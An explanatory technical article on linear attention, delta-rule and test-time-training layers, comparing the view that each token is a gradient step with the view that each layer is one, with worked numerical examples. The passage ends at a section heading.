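# Optimization across tokens and optimization across layers in linear attention and test-time-training models

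## Background: positions, layers and gradient descent

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers to predict the next one. Training sets the model's parameters, which then stay fixed. Yet a trained model often gets better at a task partway through a text, after a few worked examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. One family of explanations is that the model runs an optimization algorithm as it processes the text, fitting something to the tokens so far and using the fit to predict.

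In one version of this explanation, the optimizer takes a step for each new token, while in the other, each layer performs a step. The two versions often share a loss function and even a formula, so they are easy to confuse.

### The grid

The tokens of a text and the layers of a network can be laid out as a grid, with a column for each token position, indexed by $t$, and a row for each layer, indexed by $l$. The order of the layers is the network's depth. Each cell holds a vector $x_t^{(l)}$, a list of numbers that represents token $t$ after layer $l$. *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (Zhang, 2026) uses this two-axis picture to describe an asymmetry in the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The transformer mixes information along the sequence in a way that depends on the content, but usually combines it along depth by plain addition.

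The addition works as follows. The model starts a column with the token's embedding $x_t^{(0)}$, a learned vector for that token, and each layer adds its output $\delta_t^{(l)}$ to what is already there:

$$x_t^{(l)} = x_t^{(l-1)} + \delta_t^{(l)}$$

The vector entering any layer is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers below. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

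Most of the computation in a layer happens separately at each token position. In the original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), half of each encoder layer is a small feed-forward network that processes every position separately and identically. Attention moves information between positions by taking it from the residual streams of some tokens and adding it to the stream of another.

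The recurrent layers discussed here carry information between tokens in a state $S$, usually a matrix, which the layer updates at each token and keeps for the next. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) indexes this state by both layer and position. Some formulas below drop the double index, but every layer has its own state, which is never passed to the layer above. The state starts empty at the beginning of the text and persists until the end. The residual stream passes through the layers at a single position and starts afresh from the embedding at each new token.

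A model that predicts the next token must not have access to that token, so a causal mask lets each position use only itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues implemented the mask by setting the attention scores of forbidden connections to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. On the grid, information can move up and to the right but never to the left. For example, nothing in columns 1 to 5 can depend on token 6 at any layer, so those columns stay the same when token 6 arrives.

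### Attention with and without the softmax

A layer multiplies the vector $x_t$ at position $t$ by three matrices to get a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$, a key $k_t = W_K x_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V x_t$. The key is the address where the layer writes the value, and the query is the address it reads from. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are among the slow weights, the ordinary parameters that stay fixed after training.

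Softmax attention, in its causal form, computes the output $y_t$ as a weighted average of the values so far:

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,\frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(k_j^\top q_t/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of a key. The layer takes the dot product of the current query with every key, then applies a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total so that the weights sum to one. The exponential makes the lookup sharp, because a key that matches somewhat better than the others receives a much larger weight. But the layer must store every past key and value and go through all of them at each new token, so the total work grows with the square of the length of the text.

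Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, wanted to avoid that price. Their move is easiest to follow in its barest form, which Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, reach by simply deleting the softmax:

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q_t = S_t\,q_t$$

All that happens in the middle is that the brackets move. But the new bracket no longer contains the query, so the layer can build it up as the tokens arrive:

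$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad S_0 = 0$$

In linear attention, each token adds the outer product $v_t k_t^\top$ to a running sum, and the query then multiplies that sum. The outer product is a matrix containing every product of an entry of the value with an entry of the key. If the exponential were kept, the query could not be factored out of the sum, because no finite set of features splits the exponential of a dot product exactly into a part for the key and a part for the query.

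Katharopoulos and colleagues kept a normalizing denominator and passed keys and queries through a function that keeps the scores positive. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) reports that later models dropped the denominator because it made training unstable. Only the simpler formula above matters for what follows.

The gain in speed was large: up to 4,000 times faster on autoregressive prediction of very long sequences, by the 2020 paper's own measurement. There is a cost in memory, though, and one can read it off the formula. Suppose the query is exactly the first key. The layer then returns

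$$S_t k_1 = v_1 (k_1^\top k_1) + v_2 (k_2^\top k_1) + \dots + v_t (k_t^\top k_1)$$

If the keys have length one and are all orthogonal to each other, every term but the first vanishes and the answer is exactly $v_1$. But at most $d$ keys can be orthogonal to each other in $d$ dimensions, so in a text of more than $d$ tokens some keys must overlap, and the stored value comes back mixed with others. Irie and Gershman note that plain linear attention performs well below softmax attention in practice.

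Designers have two common remedies. A forget gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks the old state before each write. The delta rule writes only the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for that key, scaled by a write strength $\beta_t$. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention, a recent design of this kind that pairs three such layers with one layer of global attention.

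The state is also called the fast weights. In $y_t = S_t q_t$, the matrix $S_t$ plays the same role as the weight matrix in a one-layer network with input $q_t$, but it changes at every token. Slow weights, which do not change from token to token, control these changes, so Irie and Gershman describe the slow network as one that programs the fast one. If a rule changes a network's weights after each example, it is reasonable to ask whether the changes amount to training.

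### Least squares, one example at a time or all at once

Training needs a loss. For a memory of keys and values the obvious candidate is least-squares regression: find the matrix $S$ that, applied to each key, comes as close as possible to the matching value. With the pairs up to position $t$ as data, the loss is

$$L_t(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert v_i - S k_i\rVert^2$$

An exact minimizer has a closed form, but computing it generally requires inverting a matrix built from the keys, which is slow to do at every token. Gradient descent is faster. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Here it is $\sum_i (S k_i - v_i)k_i^\top$, so each pair contributes its error, $S k_i - v_i$, multiplied by its key. A gradient step subtracts $\beta$ times the gradient from $S$, where $\beta$ is a small step size.

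Batch gradient descent computes the gradient over all the pairs, takes a step, and then does the same again from the new point:

$$S^{(j)} = S^{(j-1)} - \beta \sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(S^{(j-1)}k_i - v_i\big)k_i^\top$$

Online gradient descent takes one step per pair, in order of arrival, and never goes back:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t\,\big(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t\big)k_t^\top$$

A toy case in which the keys, values and state are single numbers shows how much the choice between batch and online updates matters. Both keys are 1, and the values are 2 and then 4, so the best fit is 3. Both methods start from zero with a step size of one half. The batch method adds half of 2 + 4 in its first step, which brings it to 3, and it stays there. The online method reaches 1 after the first pair and 2.5 after the second. If the order of the pairs is reversed, the batch method still reaches 3, but the online method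 ends at 2. With a step size this large, the most recent pair has the most influence on the online result, which may or may not be desirable in a memory of a text.

The two formulas also use different counters. The online formula takes one step per example, so its only counter is the position $t$. The batch formula has a second counter, $j$, for the number of times the algorithm has gone over the same data. Moving to the next position changes the data, so $j$ cannot correspond to position. It can correspond to depth, because a causal attention layer at position $t$ has access to every pair up to $t$, and the layer above has access to the same positions again.

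### Which way do the steps run?

There are two readings of how a sequence model could learn from its context by optimization. In the per-token reading, the layer optimizes across positions, updating $S$ once for each token. In the per-layer reading, the network optimizes across depth, with one iteration for each layer.

The two readings allow different amounts of optimization. Elhage and colleagues give 96 layers for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, so on the per-layer reading it can run at most 96 iterations, however long the text. On the per-token reading, the number of steps grows with the text, but each step uses one new example. The readings also differ in how much parallel computation they require. Designers of sequence layers look for updates that a chip can compute for many positions in parallel during training. Layers run one after another anyway, as González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues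 (2026) observe in *Depth Memory*, so an optimizer that works across layers can use steps that do not parallelize.

In 2020, Katharopoulos and colleagues called their model a recurrent network and specified that the recurrence was over time and not depth, unlike the earlier Universal Transformer, which applies a shared layer repeatedly. Later discussions have not always separated the two axes as carefully, partly because this distinction often comes up alongside a different one, about where the loss came from.

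Sometimes a designer writes the loss down and builds the layer to reduce it. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, do this with their Mesa layer, which returns the exact solution of a regularized least-squares problem over all the keys and values so far. Nobody needs an experiment to find out that such a layer minimizes its inner loss, the loss on keys and values that defines the state. It does so by construction, whatever its slow weights happen to be. (Training still decides what the keys and values are, and therefore what the regression is about.)

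In other cases the network has no such loss in its design. Investigators train it on next-token prediction, examine what it computes, and infer that the computation is equivalent to descending some loss. Most of the same 2023 paper is about this case. It trains transformers on synthetic sequences from simulated dynamical systems and argues that a gradient-based learning procedure, "not explicitly hardwired" in the design, formed across several layers. Such a claim is an empirical hypothesis about particular trained networks. Part of the evidence is that a linear decoder could recover the previous token almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer. The theory requires this because a later layer cannot regress each token on its predecessor unless both are in the same vector. The theory could have failed this test, but other accounts of in-context learning would make the same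 prediction, since copying the previous token is useful for much besides regression.

So one paper contains a designed loss that the layer solves at each position and an inferred loss that the network reduces across depth. It is no surprise that readers run the two distinctions together. They are independent, and examples exist for all four combinations:

| | Loss written in by the designer | Loss, if any, to be inferred from the trained network |
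|---|---|---|
| Across positions | Delta-rule layers of the regression kind; test-time-training layers, whose state is a model updated by gradient steps; the Mesa layer, which solves the problem outright | An ordinary recurrent network trained to do regression in context |
| Across depth | The Linear Depth Memory of González-Martínez and colleagues, which fits a regression to the outputs of earlier layers | The trained transformers of von Oswald and colleagues |

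People tend to forget the top right cell. Irie and Gershman recall that Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network to do regression in context as early as 2001. Any learning from the examples in that network has to happen across positions, because the recurrent state carries the earlier examples forward. But nobody wrote an inner loss into the network, so anyone who thinks it descends one has to identify that loss in the trained network.

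Linear attention fits the table less neatly. Katharopoulos and colleagues reordered the matrix multiplications in attention to reduce computation, with no inner loss in mind. Others later showed that each update to the running sum is a gradient step. This follows from algebra and needs no experiment, so in that respect linear attention belongs with the designed cases. But no designer chose the loss, and more than one loss fits.

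## The view that each token is a training step

Several research groups treat each token as a literal training step, both in linear attention and in the more elaborate layers that followed it. In their view, the state is a small model, the current token's key and value are a training example, and the update is one step of gradient descent on that example. Multiplying the state by the query then gives the updated model's prediction. A layer that processes 10,000 tokens therefore takes 10,000 training steps and discards the resulting model when the text ends.

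### Where the updates come from

Most of the mathematics is older than language models. In 1960, Widrow and Hoff published a rule that changes the weights of a linear unit in proportion to the difference between its output and the target. Engineers still use it to filter signals, under the name least mean squares. Kohonen's correlation matrix memory of 1972 stored pairs of vectors by summing their outer products, and recalled one member of a pair by multiplying the matrix by the other. A linear attention state works the same way, except that Kohonen's memory could not learn which vectors to pair, so someone had to supply them.

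Schmidhuber added learning in the early 1990s. In his fast weight controllers, one network outputs two vectors for each input, and their outer product changes the weights of a second network. Gradient descent trains the first network, which therefore learns what to store. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that linear attention is the same model apart from normalization and minor details, such as an activation function. Readers can check this equivalence from the equations. The paper also says that before 1991 no network had learned by gradient descent to compute quick changes to the fast weights of another network or of itself, though Schmidhuber has a stake in that priority claim.

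The connection also suggested a remedy for linear attention's limited memory. Once a text has more tokens than the keys have dimensions, a fixed-size state must discard some information, but an update that only adds cannot remove any. Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced the additive update with Widrow and Hoff's rule.

### One gradient step per token

Each of these updates is a gradient step on a loss that covers only the current token. For linear attention the loss is

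$$\ell_t(S) = -\,v_t^\top S k_t$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to $S$ is $-v_t k_t^\top$, so a gradient descent step of size one adds $v_t k_t^\top$ to the state, as linear attention does.

The loss keeps falling as the output $S k_t$ grows in the direction of the value, so it has no minimum. Its gradient does not depend on $S$, so the layer makes the same write whether the state already returns the right value or something far off. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, offer this as an intuitive explanation of why linear attention does worse than the delta rule at retrieving information from the context.

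Squared error can also produce the same update. The gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_t - S k_t\rVert^2$ is $(S k_t - v_t)k_t^\top$, which at $S = 0$ is again $-v_t k_t^\top$. A layer that evaluates every token's gradient at the empty state and adds them up computes linear attention. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves this, and Wang and colleagues reach the same result. The sum of those gradients is a single step of batch gradient descent. With the squared loss, the state after 10,000 tokens is therefore one step away from where it started, and each new token has added a term to that step. Linear attention takes one training step per token only with the linear loss.

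The delta rule does not have this ambiguity. It is online gradient descent on the squared error: each token changes the state by $-\beta_t(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)k_t^\top$, with the write strength $\beta_t$ as the learning rate. Schlag and colleagues presented it as a way to edit a memory. The layer looks up the old value $S_{t-1}k_t$, mixes it with the new value in the proportion $\beta_t$, removes the old value and writes the mixture. The two descriptions are equivalent, which is easy to see by multiplying the new state by the key. If the key has length one, the result is

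$$S_t k_t = (1-\beta_t)\,S_{t-1}k_t + \beta_t v_t$$

A write strength of 1 replaces the old value completely, and a write strength of 0 leaves the state unchanged. The layer computes the write strength $\beta_t$ from the vector at position $t$. Above the first layer, that vector contains information about earlier tokens, so how much the layer learns from a token can depend on the text before it.

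Irie and Gershman report that designers now typically let $\beta_t$ go up to 2. When $\beta_t$ is between 1 and 2, the step overshoots the target, but the output still ends up closer to it than before. Designers allow this because it widens the range of computations the layer can perform, not because it improves the fit to the current pair.

Adding a forget gate gives Gated DeltaNet. The layer first shrinks its state to $\alpha_t S_{t-1}$ and then takes the gradient step from there:

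$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} - \beta_t\,(\alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

In ordinary training, weight decay shrinks the weights at each step, which acts as a penalty on large weights. Irie and Gershman combine the shrinking and the gradient step into one step on a loss that includes such a penalty. They do the same for Mamba-2, a recurrent layer that amounts to linear attention with a forget gate. In the table, $S$ in the update column is the state before the token, and $\lVert S\rVert^2$ is the sum of its squared entries.

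| Layer | Loss at token $t$ | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $-v_t^\top S k_t$ | $S + v_t k_t^\top$ |
| Mamba-2 | $-v_t^\top S k_t + \tfrac{1-\alpha_t}{2}\lVert S\rVert^2$ | $\alpha_t S + v_t k_t^\top$ |
| Delta rule | $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_t - S k_t\rVert^2$ | $S - \beta_t(S k_t - v_t)k_t^\top$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\tfrac{1}{2\alpha_t}\lVert v_t - \alpha_t S k_t\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1-\alpha_t}{2\beta_t}\lVert S\rVert^2$ | $\alpha_t S - \beta_t(\alpha_t S k_t - v_t)k_t^\top$ |

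The last loss contains $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, which the layer recomputes at each token, so the penalty changes too. Changing objectives are common in online learning. But any update of the form $S_{t-1}A + B$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix, is a gradient step on some quadratic function, so the algebra alone is weak evidence that these layers are best understood as training. The view becomes more persuasive if it helps people build better layers.

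Wang and colleagues try to make this view useful by turning it into a design procedure. The designer chooses how much weight to give each past pair, what kind of function to fit to the pairs, and which algorithm to fit it with. With equal weights and a linear function, one step of batch gradient descent gives linear attention, and one gradient step per token gives the delta rule. If the weights decay with age, so that pair $i$ has weight $\alpha_{i+1}\cdots\alpha_t$ at position $t$, one batch step gives linear attention with a forget gate.

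### Two pairs with overlapping keys

A small example shows how much the choice of update matters. Suppose a layer receives two key-value pairs, with keys $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a value of 1 for both. The keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. Since the values are single numbers, the state is a row of two numbers. A perfect memory would return 1 for both keys.

After the first token, linear attention and the delta rule have the same state, $(1, 0)$. This state returns 1 for $k_1$ and, because the two keys overlap, 0.6 for $k_2$, which the layer has not yet received.

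At the second token, linear attention adds the whole of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and ends at $(1.6, 0.8)$, which returns 1.6 for both keys. The delta rule first subtracts the 0.6 that the state already returns for $k_2$ from the target of 1. With a write strength of 1, it therefore adds only $0.4 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ and ends at $(1.24, 0.32)$. This state returns exactly 1 for $k_2$, but it returns 1.24 for $k_1$, up from the correct value of 1 before the update.

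| Update | State after token 1 | State after token 2 | Returned for $k_1$ | Returned for $k_2$ | Squared-error loss on both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (1, 0) | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| Delta rule, $\beta = 1$ | (1, 0) | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 1 | 0.029 |
| Gated delta rule, $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 1$ | (1, 0) | (1.176, 0.368) | 1.176 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Exact least squares | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

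This damage to earlier pairs is called interference. When the delta rule writes at position $t$, the output for an earlier key $k_i$ changes by

$$\beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,(k_t^\top k_i)$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Here the delta rule changes the output for $k_1$ by $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. Linear attention writes the full value of 1, so its output for $k_1$ changes by 0.6. The overlap is the same in both cases, so the delta rule changes the output less only because it writes less. Neither update accounts for the effect on $k_1$, because the loss at the second token covers only the second pair.

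The forget gate helps in this example because it lowers a value that interference raises. If the keys had been orthogonal, the same gate would have reduced the recall of the first value from 1 to 0.9 with no benefit.

With an empty state, the squared-error loss on both pairs is 1. The first write lowers it to 0.08. At the second write, the delta rule lowers it further, to 0.029, while linear attention raises it to 0.36. The linear loss, however, falls at both tokens under linear attention, from 0 to −1.6 to −3.2. Whether the second write improved linear attention's memory therefore depends on which loss we take the layer to be minimizing.

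Exact least squares avoids the interference because it takes the overlaps between keys into account. For a large enough set of keys, the exact state is

$$S_t = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The first bracket is the linear attention state. The second measures how the keys overlap, and multiplying by its inverse turns $(1.6, 0.8)$ into $(1, 0.5)$. Wang and colleagues therefore describe linear attention as least squares with the second bracket left out. Leaving it out gives the same result only when the keys have length one and do not overlap.

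The delta rule could also reach $(1, 0.5)$ with more data. If the text repeated both pairs, the error for $k_1$ would fall from 0.24 to about 0.09, and with further repetitions it would approach zero. But the layer takes one step per token and does not return to earlier tokens. The Mesa layer solves the problem exactly, though this may not make for a better language model.

### Test-time-training layers

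Sun and colleagues designed a recurrent layer around the idea of training. A recurrent layer has to compress a long text into a state of fixed size. Training a language model compresses a far larger body of text into a fixed set of weights, which capture a good deal of its structure. So they made the layer's state a model and each update to it a training step. They call this a test-time-training layer because it keeps training the state on whatever text the finished network processes.

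The state $S$ now stands for all the weights of a function $f$, and the layer computes

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t \nabla \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(k_t; S_{t-1}) - v_t\rVert^2, \qquad y_t = f(q_t; S_t)$$

If $f$ is a plain linear map, this is the delta rule. Sun and colleagues built TTT-Linear, which uses a linear map, and TTT-MLP, which uses a two-layer network. In both, $f$ also includes a normalization step and a connection that adds the input to the output, which keep the inner training stable.

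Backpropagation gives the update for a two-layer state. Leaving out those two additions, let $f(k) = B\,\sigma(Ak)$, where $A$ and $B$ are matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. Write $h = \sigma(Ak_t)$ for the hidden features and $e = f(k_t) - v_t$ for the error. The gradient step changes both matrices:

$$B \leftarrow B - \beta_t\, e\, h^\top, \qquad A \leftarrow A - \beta_t\,\big[(B^\top e)\odot\sigma'(Ak_t)\big]\,k_t^\top$$

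Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and both updates use the old matrices. Each matrix still changes by an outer product. The output matrix $B$ follows the delta rule, with the features $h$ as its key. Once the error in square brackets is known, $A$ follows the linear attention update, with that error as the value. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition, including a forget gate, to speed up such layers. The advantage over a linear state is that the layer can learn new features from the text as well as new ways to combine existing ones.

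The drawback is speed. Each gradient depends on the state after the previous token, so the layer cannot compute the gradients in parallel. Sun and colleagues compromised by grouping tokens into mini-batches of 16 and evaluating every gradient in a group at the state that entered it. If the group starts after position $s$, then for each position $t$ in it

$$S_t = S_s - \sum_{j=s+1}^{t}\beta_j\nabla\ell_j(S_s)$$

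where $\ell_j$ is the squared-error loss on pair $j$. With groups of one token, this is online gradient descent. With a single group that spans the whole text, a linear map and an empty starting state, it is linear attention again, up to the write strengths. In the example above, a group of two would evaluate both gradients at zero and end at $(1.6, 0.8)$.

This gave Sun and colleagues a setting they could vary, and it provides the best evidence for their approach. They started with a 125-million-parameter model equivalent to linear attention and added their changes one at a time. Together, the changes lowered perplexity, a measure of next-token prediction error, from 15.23 to 11.09. The largest single improvement, from 14.05 to 12.35, came from reducing the group size from all 2,048 tokens to 16. A learned write strength then lowered perplexity to 11.99. They argue that the smaller groups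 would have been hard to discover without thinking of the layer as training.

This argument has some merit, but besides increasing the number of gradient steps, the change made each write depend on what earlier groups had stored, which allows a layer to correct old entries. Schlag and colleagues had expected such corrections to help three years earlier, based on memory capacity. The result is good evidence that error correction helps, but it doesn't show that the benefit comes from running more optimizer steps.

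Sun and colleagues also measured the inner loss in a model of the same size. Each step lowered the loss on the current token, as a gradient step of suitable size should. The gap between the updated state's loss and the loss the initial state would have had on the same token grew as the text went on. This growth, which the construction does not guarantee, suggests that what the state learned from earlier tokens helped with later ones.

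In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, TTT-Linear performed about as well as Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, on texts of 2,000 tokens. On texts of 8,000 tokens, TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP both did better than Mamba for the same amount of training computation. On books, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens of context, while those of both TTT models kept improving up to 32,000. All three models have states of fixed size, so these results fit the claim that training is a good way to compress a long text. TTT-MLP did worse than TTT-Linear in short contexts and better in long ones, as one would expect if its larger state helps only when there is enough to learn.

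Later work reduced the slowdown. With a linear state, the text can be divided into chunks without changing the result. Yang and colleagues rewrote the delta rule as linear attention in which the corrections $u_t = \beta_t(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)$ replace the values. In the two-pair example, the corrections are 1 and 0.4. Yang and colleagues found a way to compute the corrections for many tokens at once and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The model outperformed Mamba and a gated version of linear attention.

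A nonlinear state does not allow such an exact shortcut, so grouping tokens changes the algorithm. ParaTTT starts from a guess at all the hidden-layer gradients and refines it in parallel passes. The exact token-by-token sequence is a fixed point of this process, so once the gradients are right, another pass leaves them unchanged. On texts of 4,000 tokens, two passes matched the accuracy of TTT-MLP's grouping and ran 32 times faster. ParaTTT models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters had lower perplexity and better recall than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. During generation, the model has only one new token at a time, so it uses the exact update.

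If the update is a training step, designers can also borrow other tools from training. Titans, another design with a small network as its state, adds momentum and weight decay. Momentum keeps a running sum $M_t$ of past steps, so that a write continues to have an effect at later tokens:

$$M_t = \mu_t M_{t-1} - \beta_t\nabla\ell_t(S_{t-1}), \qquad S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + M_t$$

The momentum factor $\mu_t$ controls how much of the previous step carries over. In the two-pair example, with a linear state, $\mu = 0.5$ and no forgetting, the second token repeats half of the first write and the state ends at $(1.74, 0.32)$. It returns 1.74 for the first key and 1.3 for the second, which is worse than the plain delta rule. Momentum is useful when successive gradients point in similar directions and one step is not enough. Here the first step had already fitted its pair perfectly, so repeating half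 of it added error.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Those who hold the per-token view say that remembering keys and values helps a model predict the next word because a second training process adjusts the network to make it help. Sun and colleagues call the updates to the state the inner loop and the ordinary training of the network the outer loop. The outer loop adjusts the slow weights, including those that set the write strength, to improve next-token prediction. The initial state can also be one of the slow weights.

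To train the slow weights, the outer loop must compute how changing them would alter the inner updates and, through those, the prediction. This requires differentiating through the inner updates, which means taking gradients of gradients.

The two-pair example shows the effect if the second write strength $\beta_2$ is left free. When the text later requires the value for $k_2$, the layer returns $0.6 + 0.4\beta_2$, so outer training pushes $\beta_2$ up towards 1. When the text requires the value for $k_1$ instead, the layer returns $1 + 0.24\beta_2$, so outer training pushes $\beta_2$ down towards 0. If both cases are equally common and the outer loss is squared error, the loss is lowest when $\beta_2$ is about 0.74. The inner step on its own has no information about which key will matter later, but outer training runs over many texts and can adjust the write strength to suit them.

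The outer loop can also change the keys. If it rotates $k_2$ until it is orthogonal to $k_1$, the interference disappears and a write strength of 1 is best for both. So the slow weights determine both the inner problem and how fast the layer learns it. Sun and colleagues describe outer training as selecting a task from a family of tasks. They consider this arguably the most important part of the method, because the task determines which features the state learns.

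Outer training therefore favors a low inner loss only when it improves prediction. For example, a layer whose values are all zero would achieve a perfect inner loss with an empty state, but it would be useless. Trained layers could depend on their inner steps in some way other than reducing the inner loss, which is why experiments that replace gradient descent in the inner loop with gradient ascent are relevant to the debate.

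Irie and Gershman compare training the slow weights to the evolution of an ability to learn, and updating the fast weights to learning during a lifetime. They argue that language modeling suits this arrangement because each new token is also the correct answer to the network's previous prediction. Training on many different texts therefore gives the network practice at learning from this feedback.

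### Nested Learning

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of the claim. It describes an entire model and its training procedure as a set of optimization problems, some nested and some parallel, each compressing its own stream of data. On this account, an architecture and an optimizer are the same kind of thing at different levels, since a recurrent layer compresses tokens into its state and an optimizer such as Adam compresses gradients into its running averages.

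The outer products make the comparison less strange than it sounds. Take an ordinary linear layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's output. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix to

$$W - \eta\,\delta\,x^\top$$

This update has the same form as a linear attention write, with $x$ as the key and $-\eta\delta$ as the value. The layer's weights at the end of training are its initial weights plus the sum of these writes. Behrouz and colleagues conclude that pre-training is itself a form of in-context learning, with the whole training set as the context. Momentum is likewise a running sum, but with decay, like the Mamba-2 state in the table above.

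The levels differ mainly in how often they update. In a trained transformer, attention responds to every token, while the feed-forward weights no longer change. Behrouz and colleagues propose memories that update at various rates between these extremes. Their model, Hope, combines such memories with a layer that learns how to modify itself. They report promising results in language modeling, continual learning and long-context tasks.

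Those results support the design, and perhaps the framework's value as a source of ideas. They are much weaker evidence that the framework correctly describes other models. Because the same description applies equally to attention, recurrent layers, Adam and pre-training, it is hard to say what result would count against it. The narrower claims about particular layers are easier to test because they specify a loss and a step for each token.

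### Delta-rule layers in released models

Delta-rule layers have moved from small experiments into very large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens, and most of its layers use Kimi Delta Attention. Kimi Delta Attention is a gated delta rule with a separate forget gate for each channel of the state, so some parts of the memory can fade faster than others. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* counts 69 such layers out of 93, with global attention in the other 24. The previous Kimi model used softmax attention in every layer.

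The per-token view fits Kimi K3's 24 global layers less well. Sun and colleagues include softmax attention in their framework, but as a different type of learner, one that stores its training examples and predicts by averaging over the relevant ones. Its update adds the new key and value to a list, which does not resemble a gradient step, so the claim that each token is a training step covers about three quarters of the model's layers.

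Smaller experiments help explain why designers keep some full attention. Yang and colleagues tried two mixtures. One alternated delta-rule layers with attention over a sliding window of recent tokens, and the other used only two global attention layers. Both improved on strong transformer baselines. *Linear Attention Architectures* compared 350-million-parameter models trained on 15 billion tokens and found that mixing in full attention generally lowered the loss but slowed training. In those runs, Kimi Delta Attention reached the lowest loss, and a model made entirely of Gated DeltaNet layers trained fastest.

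## The view that each layer is a training step

Softmax attention fits the per-token view poorly, but its stored list of keys and values suits optimization across layers. Each layer can take a gradient step on all the key-value pairs at once, so the network trains a small model as the tokens pass through the layers.

The standard construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner of the Mesa layer paper with the same lead author. The 2023 paper gives weights that make a linear attention layer perform exactly one step of batch gradient descent, then tests whether ordinary training finds the same weights.

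### Building a gradient step out of attention

The task is linear regression. Each token holds an input and its label, which correspond to the key $k_i$ and the value $v_i$ used so far. The label has its own slot in the token's vector. The slot's contents, $r_i$, start as $v_i$ and change from layer to layer. One more token holds the query $q$, with a zero in its label slot.

The construction fixes four matrices. The key and query matrices both copy the input and ignore the label slot, so the attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $k_i^\top k_j$. The value matrix does the opposite: it ignores the input and returns $-r_i$. An output matrix then multiplies everything by a step size $\beta$. With these weights, layer $l$ changes the label slot of token $j$ to

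$$r_j^{(l)} = r_j^{(l-1)} - \beta\sum_i r_i^{(l-1)}\,(k_i^\top k_j)$$

and leaves the inputs alone.

To see why this is gradient descent, suppose that a matrix $S^{(l-1)}$ has already been fitted to the pairs and that $r_i^{(l-1)}$ is the error it leaves, $v_i - S^{(l-1)}k_i$. One step of batch gradient descent on the squared error gives

$$S^{(l)} = S^{(l-1)} + \beta\sum_i r_i^{(l-1)}\,k_i^\top$$

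Multiplying by $k_j$ shows that this step raises the prediction for $k_j$ by $\beta\sum_i r_i^{(l-1)}(k_i^\top k_j)$. The error on pair $j$ falls by the same amount, which is also what the attention layer subtracts from the label slot. Before the first layer, $S^{(0)} = 0$, so the error equals the label stored in the slot. The slot therefore contains the current error after every layer.

Each layer changes the data, whereas ordinary training changes the weights. This works because squared error depends only on the difference between the label and the prediction, so lowering the label has the same effect as raising the prediction.

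The query token goes through the same subtraction. Its slot starts at zero, so after $l$ layers it holds $-S^{(l)}q$, and reversing the sign gives the prediction. The other tokens must not use the query token as an example, because it has no label. Including it would have no effect in the first layer, where its slot is zero, but from the second layer on it would feed the network's own prediction back in as data.

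The matrix $S^{(l)}$ does not appear explicitly in the network. The sum inside one linear attention layer, written as a fast-weight state, is $\sum_i r_i k_i^\top$ (up to sign), which is only the latest step. The implied weights are $\beta$ times the sum of these states over all layers so far. In the delta rule, by contrast, a single layer's state holds the whole fitted model.

### The two pairs, layer by layer

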